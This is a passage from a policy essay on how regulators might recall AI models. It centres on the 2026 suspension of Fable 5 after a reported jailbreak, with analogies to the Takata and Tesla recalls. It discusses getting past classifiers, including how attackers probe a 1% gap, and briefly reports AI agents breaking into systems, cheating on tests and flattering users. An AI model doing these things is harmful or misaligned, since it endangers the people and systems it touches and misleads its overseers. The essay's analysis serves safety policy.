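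Of these cases, Bracco fits an AI recall best. The FTC needed a long proceeding for each company, and Universal-Rundle's lasted four years. But only a handful of developers make the leading AI models, and testers could have repeated Amazon's work on all of those models within days, so a regulator can hardly say that it lacked the staff to check. Moog and Universal-Rundle had also broken a law that applied to their competitors, whereas Commerce restricted Fable 5 without first accusing Anthropic of breaking any rule. The FTC cases are a better guide when a regulator has finished investigating one developer and is still investigating the rest.

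Anthropic could not have relied on Friedman's ruling, which rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, because export controls are exempt from that act. The company would have needed a claim like Olech's, and Commerce could have answered it by pointing to what Mythos can do. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* notes that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic was still in force in June, although legal commentators had predicted in March that it would quickly fail.

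### Did the government single out Anthropic?

The suspicion that it did rests largely on that earlier dispute. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models, and Anthropic became the first American company to receive the label. It was still challenging the label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if Commerce had a real security concern, it would have treated other developers the same way, since the technique also worked on GPT-5.5.

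That comparison understates Anthropic's complaint. Alex Stamos, the open letter's organiser, told Hendrix that Amazon had got past a filter that "doesn't even exist on other models". Anyone could ask GPT-5.5 to do the same work. If so, the government punished Anthropic for the failure of a precaution that its rivals had not taken.

Stamos offered two explanations, and the published evidence fits both. The charitable one was that officials worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they did not fully understand. The other was that they wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

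The best reason to treat Anthropic differently is that Mythos was more capable. Stamos himself called it probably the best model for finding software flaws, and he told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully automated attack.

The size of the gap is less clear. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models. If both had a 25% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would still differ in about four comparisons out of five. But a test this small could also miss a large gap.

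Anthropic's reported refusal to fix the bypass could be another good reason. But a refusal distinguishes Anthropic only from companies that agreed to the same request, and there is no public sign that officials asked OpenAI to stop GPT-5.5 from doing the work described in Amazon's report.

Forecast International also cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. Verification by the agency would make the finding more reliable, but it would not show that the same requests failed on other models.

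The government's conduct later in the year is mixed evidence about its motives. The government ordered no recall after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although this was arguably worse than anything in Amazon's report. But the model most responsible was never on sale, so there was little to recall. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, including one on sale, and faced no US recall order for them either, which suggests that officials weren't just looking for excuses to punish the company.

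Bad faith is therefore unproven, but the government did not meet the standard in Bracco, because it never published a reason that outsiders could test against the other models. Just Security suggested early on that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. According to Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, the administration instead told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order.

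### Rate, reach and capability

Choosing the model with the worst measured failure rate is the easiest rule to defend. It gives every developer a reason to avoid coming last, and a developer can check the result by repeating the tests. A company already in the middle of the ranking has less reason to improve. Developers may also train their models to do well on the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing it.

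Testers should measure how much dangerous help a user can obtain, whether by a trick or just by asking. If they instead count how often they get past a safeguard, a model with no safeguard on that subject gets a perfect score. Anthropic, which deliberately blocked many harmless requests as a margin of safety, would look worse than a rival that blocked nothing, and the easiest way for it to improve its score would be to remove the filter.

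Withdrawing the model with the most users affects the most people, but it can increase harm if they switch to a less reliable product. Suppose that people give model P 10 million tasks a day, of which one in 1,000 fails dangerously, and give model Q 1 million tasks, of which one in 100 fails dangerously. Each model causes 10,000 dangerous failures a day, for a total of 20,000. If the regulator withdraws P and all its users move to Q, the total rises to 110,000 a day. If it withdraws Q and all its users move to P, the total falls to 11,000.

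| Situation | Tasks on P | Tasks on Q | Dangerous failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on sale | 10 million | 1 million | 20,000 |
| P withdrawn | None | 11 million | 110,000 |
| Q withdrawn | 11 million | None | 11,000 |

The number of users matters even less for deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker needs only one model that works. A rule based on user numbers would also penalise developers for making popular products and give small developers little reason to be careful. Popularity is a better guide to where a regulator should begin inspections, since correcting a flaw in a widely used model helps the most people.

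The third rule, acting first against the newest or most capable model, was roughly the government's approach in June. A more capable model can do more harm when its safeguards fail, so capability is a legitimate reason to act against it first. Newness is a poor substitute for capability, and a developer's latest model may have its best safeguards. But the newest model is usually the least disruptive to remove. Stamos thought that withdrawing Opus 4.8, an older model that many companies had built into their systems, would have caused serious failures around the world, whereas few had come to rely on Fable 5 in three days.

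A rule based on capability encourages developers to hide what their models can do. Stamos thinks Anthropic partly brought the order on itself by presenting Mythos as far beyond every other model. Next time, a company might publish fewer test results or describe its model more modestly, and the public would learn less about the danger. To prevent this, the regulator would have to run its own capability tests, the same for every developer, and announce in advance the level at which stricter rules apply. A company might also keep its best model for internal use, which would protect the public from jailbreaks but not from accidents like OpenAI's.

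### Making it pay to look for flaws

Every rule depends on information, and developers hold most of it. Suppose that a company finds a flaw in its own model and considers only the cost to itself. Reporting the flaw costs it S. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that somebody else will reveal the flaw, which would cost it H. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if:

S < q × H

If the regulator withdraws the model whether the developer reports the flaw or is caught hiding it, the developer loses about the same amount either way, so it can expect to lose less by staying silent unless discovery is certain. If there is a 20% chance that someone else will reveal the flaw, reporting is the better choice for the developer only if it would lose more than five times as much by being caught.

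Real companies also care about their reputations and customers, and employees may report what their managers would rather hide. Still, the formula shows what a regulator can change. The regulator can lower S by letting a developer that reports a flaw repair it without withdrawing the model, raise H with penalties for concealment, and raise q with its own audits. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline should help raise H if the state enforces it.

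Leniency for developers that report flaws must not keep a model online when the danger is immediate. If attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals, the regulator should take it offline regardless of who reported the problem. A developer that came forward could still receive a smaller fine and be allowed back on the market sooner.

A regulator would damage these incentives most by acting on the number of incidents each company disclosed, because Anthropic would then have hurt its business by searching its own test records. If every developer had to search its records, and an outside auditor checked a sample, no developer would gain by not searching.

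### Reports from competitors and investors

The fourth rule is to act against whichever developer someone reports first, which is largely how the government came to act against Fable 5. This is the worst rule if officials then stop looking at other developers. The first report depends on who happened to be testing which model, and a developer that gives outsiders generous access will attract more reports than one that gives them none.

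Amazon had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a withdrawal, which makes its finding more credible than a pure competitor's would be. But it also develops its own models. Stamos thinks Amazon did nothing wrong by testing Fable 5, because a cloud company that hosts a model shares responsibility for its safety. He considers the tests normal, and thinks the disagreement over what the filter should block was reasonable until it reached the White House.

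A regulator should want such reports, since hosts and competitors have the skill and motive to find flaws that a developer misses. It also has to prevent them from becoming a cheap way to knock out a rival's product. The following procedure would do most of that:

1. The company sends its finding to the government's testing body in writing, with the number of attempts it made, and declares its financial ties to the developer and its rivals.
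2. The testing body gives the developer the technical details the same day.
3. Government testers reproduce the finding and run the same tasks on the closest rival models, including any made by the company that sent the report.
4. The officials who decide on a recall receive the finding and the comparison together, and do not discuss the case privately with the company that reported it.

Testing the reporting company's own models would discourage malicious reports, because the company could face a recall itself. It might also discourage an honest report from a company with a weak model, so the regulator would need to accept findings from independent researchers too. In an emergency, the regulator could temporarily suspend a model first, then make the comparison within days.

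The process was different in June because Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, discussed the finding directly with White House officials and the Treasury secretary, none of whom are technical evaluators. Nothing suggests that he meant to get the model banned, but an executive with less access to the cabinet could not have had the same effect with the same evidence.

### Recalling every agent at once

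The remaining rule is to act against every developer. On 10 October 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called on developers to take all open-ended AI agents with internet access off the market until they can fix them, as a carmaker would with defective brakes (Marcus 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). He was responding to a New York Times report of an incident at Anthropic, which convinced him that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

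Two weeks earlier, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) had cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at more than one company. Marcus complained that the administration had responded with neither an investigation nor a recall. By October the administration had asked for more disclosure, which he compared to asking criminals to report their own crimes every month.

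His proposal has an advantage over the order in June because it would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors alike. Nobody could accuse the government of favouritism, and users could not simply move to another company's equally risky agent. The incidents also came from the agents' own behaviour, so a developer can stop an agent's accidental break-ins by switching it off, whereas attackers can look for another tool when a regulator withdraws one.

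The evidence for such a broad recall is weaker than the number of incidents makes it seem. Marcus acknowledged that most of them were not known to have caused real-world harm, though he reasonably asked about the rest. Tens of thousands of incidents would be alarming in a million tasks but much less so in 10 billion. A brake defect also has a known link to crashes, whereas an "incident" can be anything from a blocked login attempt to a break-in.

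Recalling every agent would also treat very different products alike, as the FDA mistakenly did with Vanilla SilQ. Gray Swan's tests showed that some agents cheat far more often than others. In a full recall, the developers of the safer agents would gain nothing from their work unless the regulator also published a test that let any agent return to the market as soon as it passed. The FDA in effect did this when it approved one company's new ranitidine.

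Marcus's rule would discourage disclosure in a different way. One company's report could shut down the whole industry, so companies would have a shared interest in keeping quiet, even though the company that reported an incident would not fall behind its rivals, since all of them would go offline together. This makes mandatory searches and outside audits even more important under Marcus's rule than under the others.

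Marcus would also need a narrower definition, because open-ended agents with internet access include programs that write code, do research and book travel, as well as ones that control a company's servers. Regulators could more easily justify setting the same requirement for every developer and aiming it at dangerous actions. For example, they could require a person's approval before an agent logs in to a system its user does not own. Any developer that could not meet the requirement would have to withdraw its agent.

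### Safeguards against favouritism

Two days before the order, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government the power that the order used against the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a model's release after an independent assessment. He would limit this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but did not specify what form it should take. In the policy framework published with the essay, Anthropic called for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against too much official discretion.

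Forecast International thinks the essay may have weakened Anthropic's position, because the government could say it had acted on one of Amodei's four risks after a third party's assessment. That argument is only partly convincing, because Amodei wanted assessors that the government had authorised and inspected, while Amazon was an investor reporting its own test.

The framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Fixed thresholds like these stop officials from deciding case by case which companies the law covers, but officials could still single out a disfavoured company among those covered, which would probably include all the leading American developers.

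The security executives' open letter dealt more directly with enforcement. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June. The signatories wanted any rules to be based on scientific evaluation and made through a democratic process, with advice from industry and academia. They also wanted officials to enforce the rules openly and fairly, give companies time to fix a flaw, and restrict a model no more than public safety required.

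Stamos added that the government should restrict only models that can produce complete, working attacks. This is a better test than whether a model can find software flaws, since many already can. It would have let officials restrict Mythos 5 based on its abilities, and it would have applied equally to the next developer whose model reached that level. To restrict Fable 5, they would have had to show that the bypass produced such attacks. Stamos also expected freely downloadable Chinese models to overtake Mythos within a year, after which the rule would restrict American companies without keeping the ability from anyone.

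Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft, where Boeing knows why the regulator acted and what it must do to fly again. Krikorian similarly wants AI developers to have a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. He has an interest in keeping models like Mythos Preview available, since Mozilla had early access to it and used it to fix 271 bugs in a single Firefox release, but these requirements would protect any developer.

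Most of these proposals would make an order easier to understand and contest, but would not require officials to explain why they left other companies alone. The regulator could explain this in a short written comparison that names the rival models it tested, gives the results in general terms, and states what made the recalled model different. If there was no time to test the rival models beforehand, the order could lapse after a few weeks unless the regulator tested them by then. Congress would also have to let courts review the comparison under the ordinary ban on arbitrary decisions, because the current exemption for export controls might keep a judge from ever reading it.

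## Phased remedies, from a patch to full withdrawal

After deciding which developers to act against, a regulator must decide how much to require of them. Withdrawing the product is the most drastic choice. A phased remedy corrects a flaw in stages, starting with the most dangerous cases, while most people keep using the product. The largest example is the US recall of Takata air bags, which began with one carmaker in 2008 and was still growing in November 2026.

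### Repairing 67 million air bags

Takata supplied air bag inflators to 19 carmakers. The propellant in them contained ammonium nitrate, which breaks down over years of heat and humidity. According to NHTSA, the degraded propellant can burn too quickly in a crash, and the pressure then bursts the metal canister and throws fragments at the people in the car.

Takata and its customers took years to see the pattern in the airbag inflator failures. NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015) gives the history. When Honda began the first recall in 2008, the suspected cause was a press at one Takata factory. Honda widened the recall several times as the explanation changed. Then NHTSA learned of six ruptures between August 2013 and May 2014, all in Florida or Puerto Rico and some in cars that no recall covered. Carmakers agreed to act in the most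 humid regions. In November 2014, after a driver's inflator failed outside those regions, NHTSA demanded that carmakers replace inflators of that type nationwide.

Takata objected that a wider recall could cause deaths by worsening the shortage of replacement parts. Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014) reported that Honda and Toyota had each repaired less than 6% of their recalled cars by then. The objection had some force, because each inflator fitted to a car in Minnesota delayed the repair of a more dangerous car in Florida. But that justifies repairing the Florida cars first, not leaving the Minnesota cars out of the recall.

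Takata admitted the defect in May 2015. By that autumn the recall covered about 23 million inflators in 19 million vehicles from 12 carmakers, and Takata could make about 850,000 replacements a month:

23,000,000 ÷ 850,000 ≈ 27 months

Even that assumed every replacement went to the United States. The carmakers therefore turned to Takata's competitors, which supplied the inflators for about 70% of the repair kits Takata produced in October 2015.

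On 3 November 2015 NHTSA ordered the carmakers to speed up repairs and fix the most dangerous vehicles first. It knew of 99 incidents in the United States, which had killed seven drivers. About one in ten drivers whose inflator ruptured had died. The carmakers ranked their vehicles by the age of the inflator, the climate where the car had been, and whether the faulty inflator was on the driver's side, the passenger's side or both.

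| Group | Typical vehicles | Enough parts by | Target for finishing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model year 2008 or earlier, exposed to a humid region, with a faulty driver's inflator | March 2016 | December 2017 |
| 2 | Other cars with a faulty driver's inflator, and humid-region cars with the riskier passenger inflators | September 2016 | December 2017 |
| 3 | Most remaining cars, with a faulty passenger inflator only | December 2016 | December 2017 |
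| 4 | Cars that had received, or would receive, a temporary replacement | Not set | December 2019 |

When NHTSA made this ranking, tests commissioned by Takata, the carmakers and the agency had not found a definite root cause for the bursting inflators. But the same inflators failed most in both the tests and the accidents, so NHTSA could decide who should get a new one first. A regulator could rank the uses of an AI model in the same way, even though nobody can fully explain why a given jailbreak works.

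The temporary replacements were new inflators of the same faulty design. They were much safer than the old ones because the propellant takes years to degrade. NHTSA advised owners to accept them and return later for a permanent repair. This approach required a second recall. According to an Associated Press story carried by WHDH, Honda later recalled 1.6 million vehicles that had received Takata-made replacements early on.

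Makers told owners of a small number of cars not to drive them, because even a short wait for a repair was too dangerous. These warnings covered certain 2001–2003 Hondas and some 2006 Ford Rangers, among others. NHTSA reported that the share of those Rangers with a repaired air bag rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, and that the share for the high-risk Hondas reached 96%. The warning was not the only reason for the Rangers' increase, because Ford also offered to tow the trucks and lend owners another vehicle.

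NHTSA told everybody else to keep driving and not to disable the air bag while they waited, because a Takata air bag was far more likely to protect someone in a crash than to injure them. The agency was comparing the danger of the flawed product with the danger of having none, as the FDA did with painkillers.

In May 2016 the recall grew to cover every Takata ammonium nitrate inflator without a drying agent, according to NHTSA's *Takata Recall Expansion*. After consulting Takata and the carmakers, NHTSA scheduled the additions by climate and age, so that cars would enter the recall before their propellant became dangerous. The first stage covered model years up to 2011 in the hottest and most humid states and up to 2004 in the coolest. The programme eventually covered about 67 million air bags in 12 priority groups.

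### Why the last repairs are the hardest

The carmakers' first big deadline was to replace nearly 20 million inflators by the end of 2017, but more than 7 million were still in cars afterwards, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018). By January 2020 they had repaired 36 million and had about 15.9 million left, Axios (2020) reported. The vehicle-history company Carfax estimated in 2024 that 6.4 million vehicles were still unrepaired, about 40% of them in the hottest and most humid states, according to The Truth About Cars' *Decade-Long Recall Effort Leaves Millions of Airbags Unrepaired*.

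Individual makers report better figures, but these may include inflators that were never replaced. Carrier Management (2024) quoted Honda as saying that it had "replaced or accounted for" more than 95% of its recalled inflators. NHTSA's data include a category for air bags that makers have resolved without replacing them. It covers cars that were scrapped, stolen or exported and, with the agency's approval, cars whose owners refused the repair or never answered. An owner who never answered may still be driving with the old inflator.

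Ruptured Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and allegedly injured at least 400. In February 2026, FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. FCA had already replaced more than 6.6 million inflators.

NHTSA reported that the independent monitor of the Takata recall found completion rates far higher than in other recalls of older vehicles. Even so, some cars remain unrepaired. These have often changed hands, so the maker no longer knows who drives them. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata's victims, asked states to require the repair before they renew a car's registration, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

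In November 2026 the recall also reached the design that was meant to solve the problem, Takata inflators that contain a drying agent. Honda recalled 810,592 US vehicles fitted with them and Toyota recalled 314,029. Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026) reported that Honda's long-term monitoring had found signs of propellant breakdown in some of these inflators. Neither company knew of a rupture in the recalled cars. Honda planned to start sending letters on 18 December but had not yet said when it would have parts, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*. Engineers found the fault this time by testing parts that had not failed, whereas in 2008 nobody looked for it until drivers had been hurt.

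### Recalls by software update

An AI developer has no parts to manufacture and no owners to trace, so most of the delays in the Takata airbag recall would not arise. Carmakers already make some repairs remotely, through software updates, and their experience suggests that fast repairs can still be inadequate.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because NHTSA thought Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers stayed alert. Autopilot steers and controls speed but relies on the driver's attention. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla added more prominent warnings and stricter attention checks through a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage, and Autopilot stayed available.

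In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because of crashes in updated cars and the results of its own tests. It soon listed 20 such crashes. Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't prove that the update failed, because even an update that halved crashes would leave some. To judge whether it worked, investigators would need the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after the update.

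NHTSA's other, stronger criticism was that part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and a driver could easily turn it off again. Inattentive drivers are probably the least likely to choose stricter supervision. AI developers run a similar risk when they let business customers stay on an older version of a model, since repairing the new version doesn't help customers who haven't switched to it.

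Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has recalled its software several times.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars drove past stopped school buses |

The two cars in the first of these recalls hit the truck minutes apart. They ran the same software, so they misjudged the truck's movement in the same way. When a whole fleet runs the same software, a few incidents are strong evidence of a systematic fault, and the company can correct every car at once. Waymo had usually done this before it filed the recall, so the recall served mainly as a public record of the fault and the repair.

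The school bus recall went less smoothly. The school district in Austin, Texas, continued to report Waymo cars passing its buses after the company had updated the software. Without the district's own cameras, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's claim that the update worked.

Software recalls can also drag on. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the FDA. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Many makers were therefore selling products with faults they had not finished fixing. Recalled devices averaged 3.4 recalls each if they had no reported clinical testing and about two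 if they had been tested. The count left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it probably misses many of the quickest corrections.

### The steps open to an AI developer

The table lists the main remedies for a flaw in an online model, roughly from the mildest to the most severe. The times are estimates and assume the developer already has the necessary systems.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Cost to users | When it fails |
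|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Days to weeks | It blocks more harmless requests | Attackers find a different technique |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Hours | Worse answers to some requests | The weaker model can do the same harm |
| Rate limits | Minutes to hours | Heavy users have to wait | Attackers need few answers or have many accounts |
| Access for vetted users only | Hours to remove the others, weeks to vet more | Everyone else loses access | A vetted user is dishonest or gets hacked |
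| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Recent improvements disappear | The earlier version has the same flaw |
| Suspension | Hours | Everyone loses access for a time | Attackers switch to an equally dangerous model |
| Retirement | Hours, if there is no notice period | Everyone loses access for good | People have copies of the model |

A developer can combine these remedies, and usually should. Training a precise classifier takes time, but sending a broad class of requests to a weaker model can reduce the danger while engineers work. Takata's temporary inflators similarly reduced the risk at once and allowed time to develop a better part. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that Fable 5 had such an arrangement from the start, and that fewer than 5% of requests went to the weaker model.

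Rate limits help against attacks that need a lot of computation, such as an agent searching a huge code base for hours, but they do little when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

Restricting access to vetted users suits capabilities that defenders need as much as attackers do. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than they help defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Low-risk dual use includes finding weaknesses that other models or tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and installing security updates.

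Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop prohibited and high-risk requests and a large share of low-risk ones. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk work until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. Blocking all high-risk work is therefore partly a substitute for vetting users. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic already gives some users access to models whose answers its classifiers do not restrict.

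Returning to an earlier version worked well for OpenAI in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when their ideas were harmful. Two days later OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said its measurements had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

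The flattery came with a particular update, so removing the update removed most of it. A jailbreak is harder to fix this way because earlier versions can usually be jailbroken too. Reverting still helps if the older model is much less capable, since a successful attacker then gets less. The FDA faced the same choice when it asked for troglitazone's withdrawal, except that the substitute was newer than the drug it replaced.

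Suspension and retirement look similar to users at first, but the developer has to repair and test a suspended model and replace a retired one. If a regulator suspends a model without saying what would count as a repair, the model is in practice retired until the regulator says otherwise.

### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier trained on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal some information, but too little to help an attacker.

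A 1% gap is larger than it sounds. If each try had exactly a 1% chance of success, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

So an attacker would have about a 63% chance of success. The chance passes 50% at 69 tries and reaches 95% at about 300, which a simple program could make in minutes.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that 1% of the ways of wording a request always get through and the other 99% never do. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because the result is the same every time, while one who sends 100 different random wordings has a 63% chance. A skilled attacker does better by studying which refusals look close to success and changing the wording accordingly.

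Repeated failures also make an attacker easier to notice. If Anthropic closed every account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker with one account would have an 18% chance of success, and would need five accounts to make 100 tries. That limit would be a real obstacle for a curious amateur but a small one for a criminal group that buys stolen accounts in bulk.

The 63% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. It also doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from each success. If Anthropic is right that the leaked answers are too vague to use, an attacker could succeed 100 times and gain little. The estimate doesn't cover other techniques either, since the 99% refers only to the one in Amazon's report. Anthropic hasn't published how many wordings it tried, so outsiders can't tell how broad the test was.

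Users paid for the repair with more false alarms. Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a small rate would matter, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 requests in a million use Amazon's technique, and that the classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

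1% × 999,900 ≈ 9,999 false alarms

About 10,100 requests would be blocked, and only one in 102 of those would be an attempt to use the technique. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about one in 11.

Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which reduces the disruption to users. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic has not said whether Opus 4.8 answers Amazon's prompts when it receives them this way. If it does, the repair moved the behaviour from one Anthropic model to another. That would be acceptable if the behaviour was as harmless as Anthropic says, but the repair would then have done little for safety. The repair would be more valuable if the bypass could also have unlocked harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do, as the government feared.

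Anthropic can narrow the classifier over time. It says it has already done this for biology, where it spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define a harmful request, consulting experts and retraining the classifier to allow more legitimate research. Starting with a broad block and then narrowing it makes sense for cybersecurity too, provided that the developer measures false alarms and goes back to reduce them. The developer has less reason to hurry once a block is in place, because refused debugging requests get little press coverage.

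### What each severity level should trigger

Anthropic's draft severity scale, CJS, promises immediate action against the worst jailbreaks but otherwise mostly leaves the response open. Anthropic is creating a team to monitor the jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. A regulator would need a response and a deadline for every level. One reasonable version is below.

| Level | Response | Deadline |
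|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the finding and repeat the test on later versions | Next release |
| CJS-1 | Include the technique in the next regular classifier update | Two months |
| CJS-2 | Send the affected requests to a weaker model and train a targeted classifier | Two days for the first, two weeks for the second |
| CJS-3 | Block the whole category of requests except for vetted users until a tested repair is ready | One day |
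| CJS-4 | Do the same at once, and suspend the model if the block fails | Hours |

The deadlines are a matter of judgement, and Congress or a regulator could choose others. It matters more that suspension comes only after a narrower measure has failed or when one plainly would fail, because blocking one category of requests leaves lawyers, teachers and most programmers with a working model.

The response should move up a level if attackers are already using the jailbreak or if the affected model controls something important, because the scale does not directly measure either. For example, an attack on a hospital calls for action without delay even if the score is low.

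By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding was CJS-0, for which this table would have required only a record and a repeat test. The new classifier went further, and the extra false alarms were unnecessary. By the government's account, the finding would probably have been CJS-4. Even then, the first step would have been to send everything related to software security to a weaker model, and to suspend Fable 5 only if testers could still get through. A broad filter is much easier to build in an evening than a precise one. It would have blocked a lot of ordinary programming, but the many people who used Fable 5 for other things could have kept using it.

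The case for suspending a model immediately is strongest when the danger is specific and attackers are known to have the technique. A jailbreak that has beaten one filter may beat the next, and officials on a Friday evening could not be sure that a hurried block would hold. If the possible harm is catastrophic, certainty is worth a few days without the model. But in June only Amazon, Anthropic and some officials were known to have the technique, and Amazon had reported it privately, so taking a day to build and test a block would have added little risk.

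### What should end a suspension

The government rejected Anthropic's first attempt at a repair and accepted the second, but it never published the standard it used to judge them. A suspension should start with a written test for ending it, and the test should match the reason for the suspension. If officials acted because a jailbreak gave attackers a new ability, the developer should have to show that attackers can no longer get that ability. It should not also have to prove that no other jailbreak exists, because no developer could do that.

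A good test would start with the reported technique and many variations of it. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 varied attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 would succeed, and about 3,000 to show fewer than 1 in 1,000. If one attempt succeeds, the 3,000 rises to about 4,700. These numbers are small for automated testing, so lack of time would be a poor reason to skip it.

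A classifier can pass that test by recognising only the old technique. Skilled testers should therefore also attack the repaired model for a fixed period with any method they choose, and the regulator should compare the result with those for models it has left on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and nobody suspended that model. If officials want a more capable model to resist attack for longer than its rivals, they should say how much longer and apply the same rule to the next equally capable model.

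CAISI, which examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards, could run both tests. The Austin school bus case showed why a developer should not be the only one to test its repair. Testers should also measure how many ordinary requests the repaired model refuses. Otherwise a developer under pressure could pass by blocking nearly everything, which would make the model almost useless.

Access can also return in stages, starting with users who pose little risk and have a strong need, which is how Mythos 5 came back in June. The regulator can then widen access as test results come in, the way NHTSA worked through its priority groups.

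A model that passes should be tested again after one month and after each major change to the classifier, which would catch most repairs that attackers had learned to get around. Tesla's update looked complete in December 2023 but was under investigation four months later, and the limits of Takata's drying agent took more than a decade to appear in some cars. If a developer still cannot pass after several months, the regulator should propose replacing the suspension with a permanent withdrawal, publish its evidence and give the developer a hearing.

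## Limiting the harm to users who depend on the model

Switching off an AI model also cuts off its legitimate users, who vastly outnumber the people trying to misuse it. Some are downstream users, meaning people and businesses whose work or products depend on the model. The June suspension hurt them less than it might have, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

### What customers lost in June

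Anthropic gave customers no warning before announcing on the evening of 12 June that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for everyone, and it apologised for the disruption. Its own chat and programming products went back to Opus 4.8 automatically, while companies whose software called Fable 5 through the API got errors, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency. Someone drafting an email could therefore carry on with a weaker model, but an automated system with no fallback stopped until an engineer changed it.

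Cloud customers also lost access to the models. Amazon told users of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown, which tracks outages, listed this one as "Minor". GitHub (2026) had offered Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, since 9 June and suspended it the same evening. Amazon and GitHub both told customers that the other Claude models still worked.

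Those models were not always good enough. Fable 5 was making solid progress on a development project for a writer at ServeTheHome, a technology site. The suspension stopped that work because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. This is one person's experience, but it shows that customers may be unable to keep working even when other models are available.

When Fable 5 was suspended, security teams lost a tool they had only begun to try. Alex Stamos told Hendrix that it had looked very promising for automating the work of security operations centres, where staff watch a company's systems for attacks. He argued that defenders need AI to keep pace with attackers, who were already using older models to find and exploit flaws. If so, the suspension hurt defenders more than attackers.

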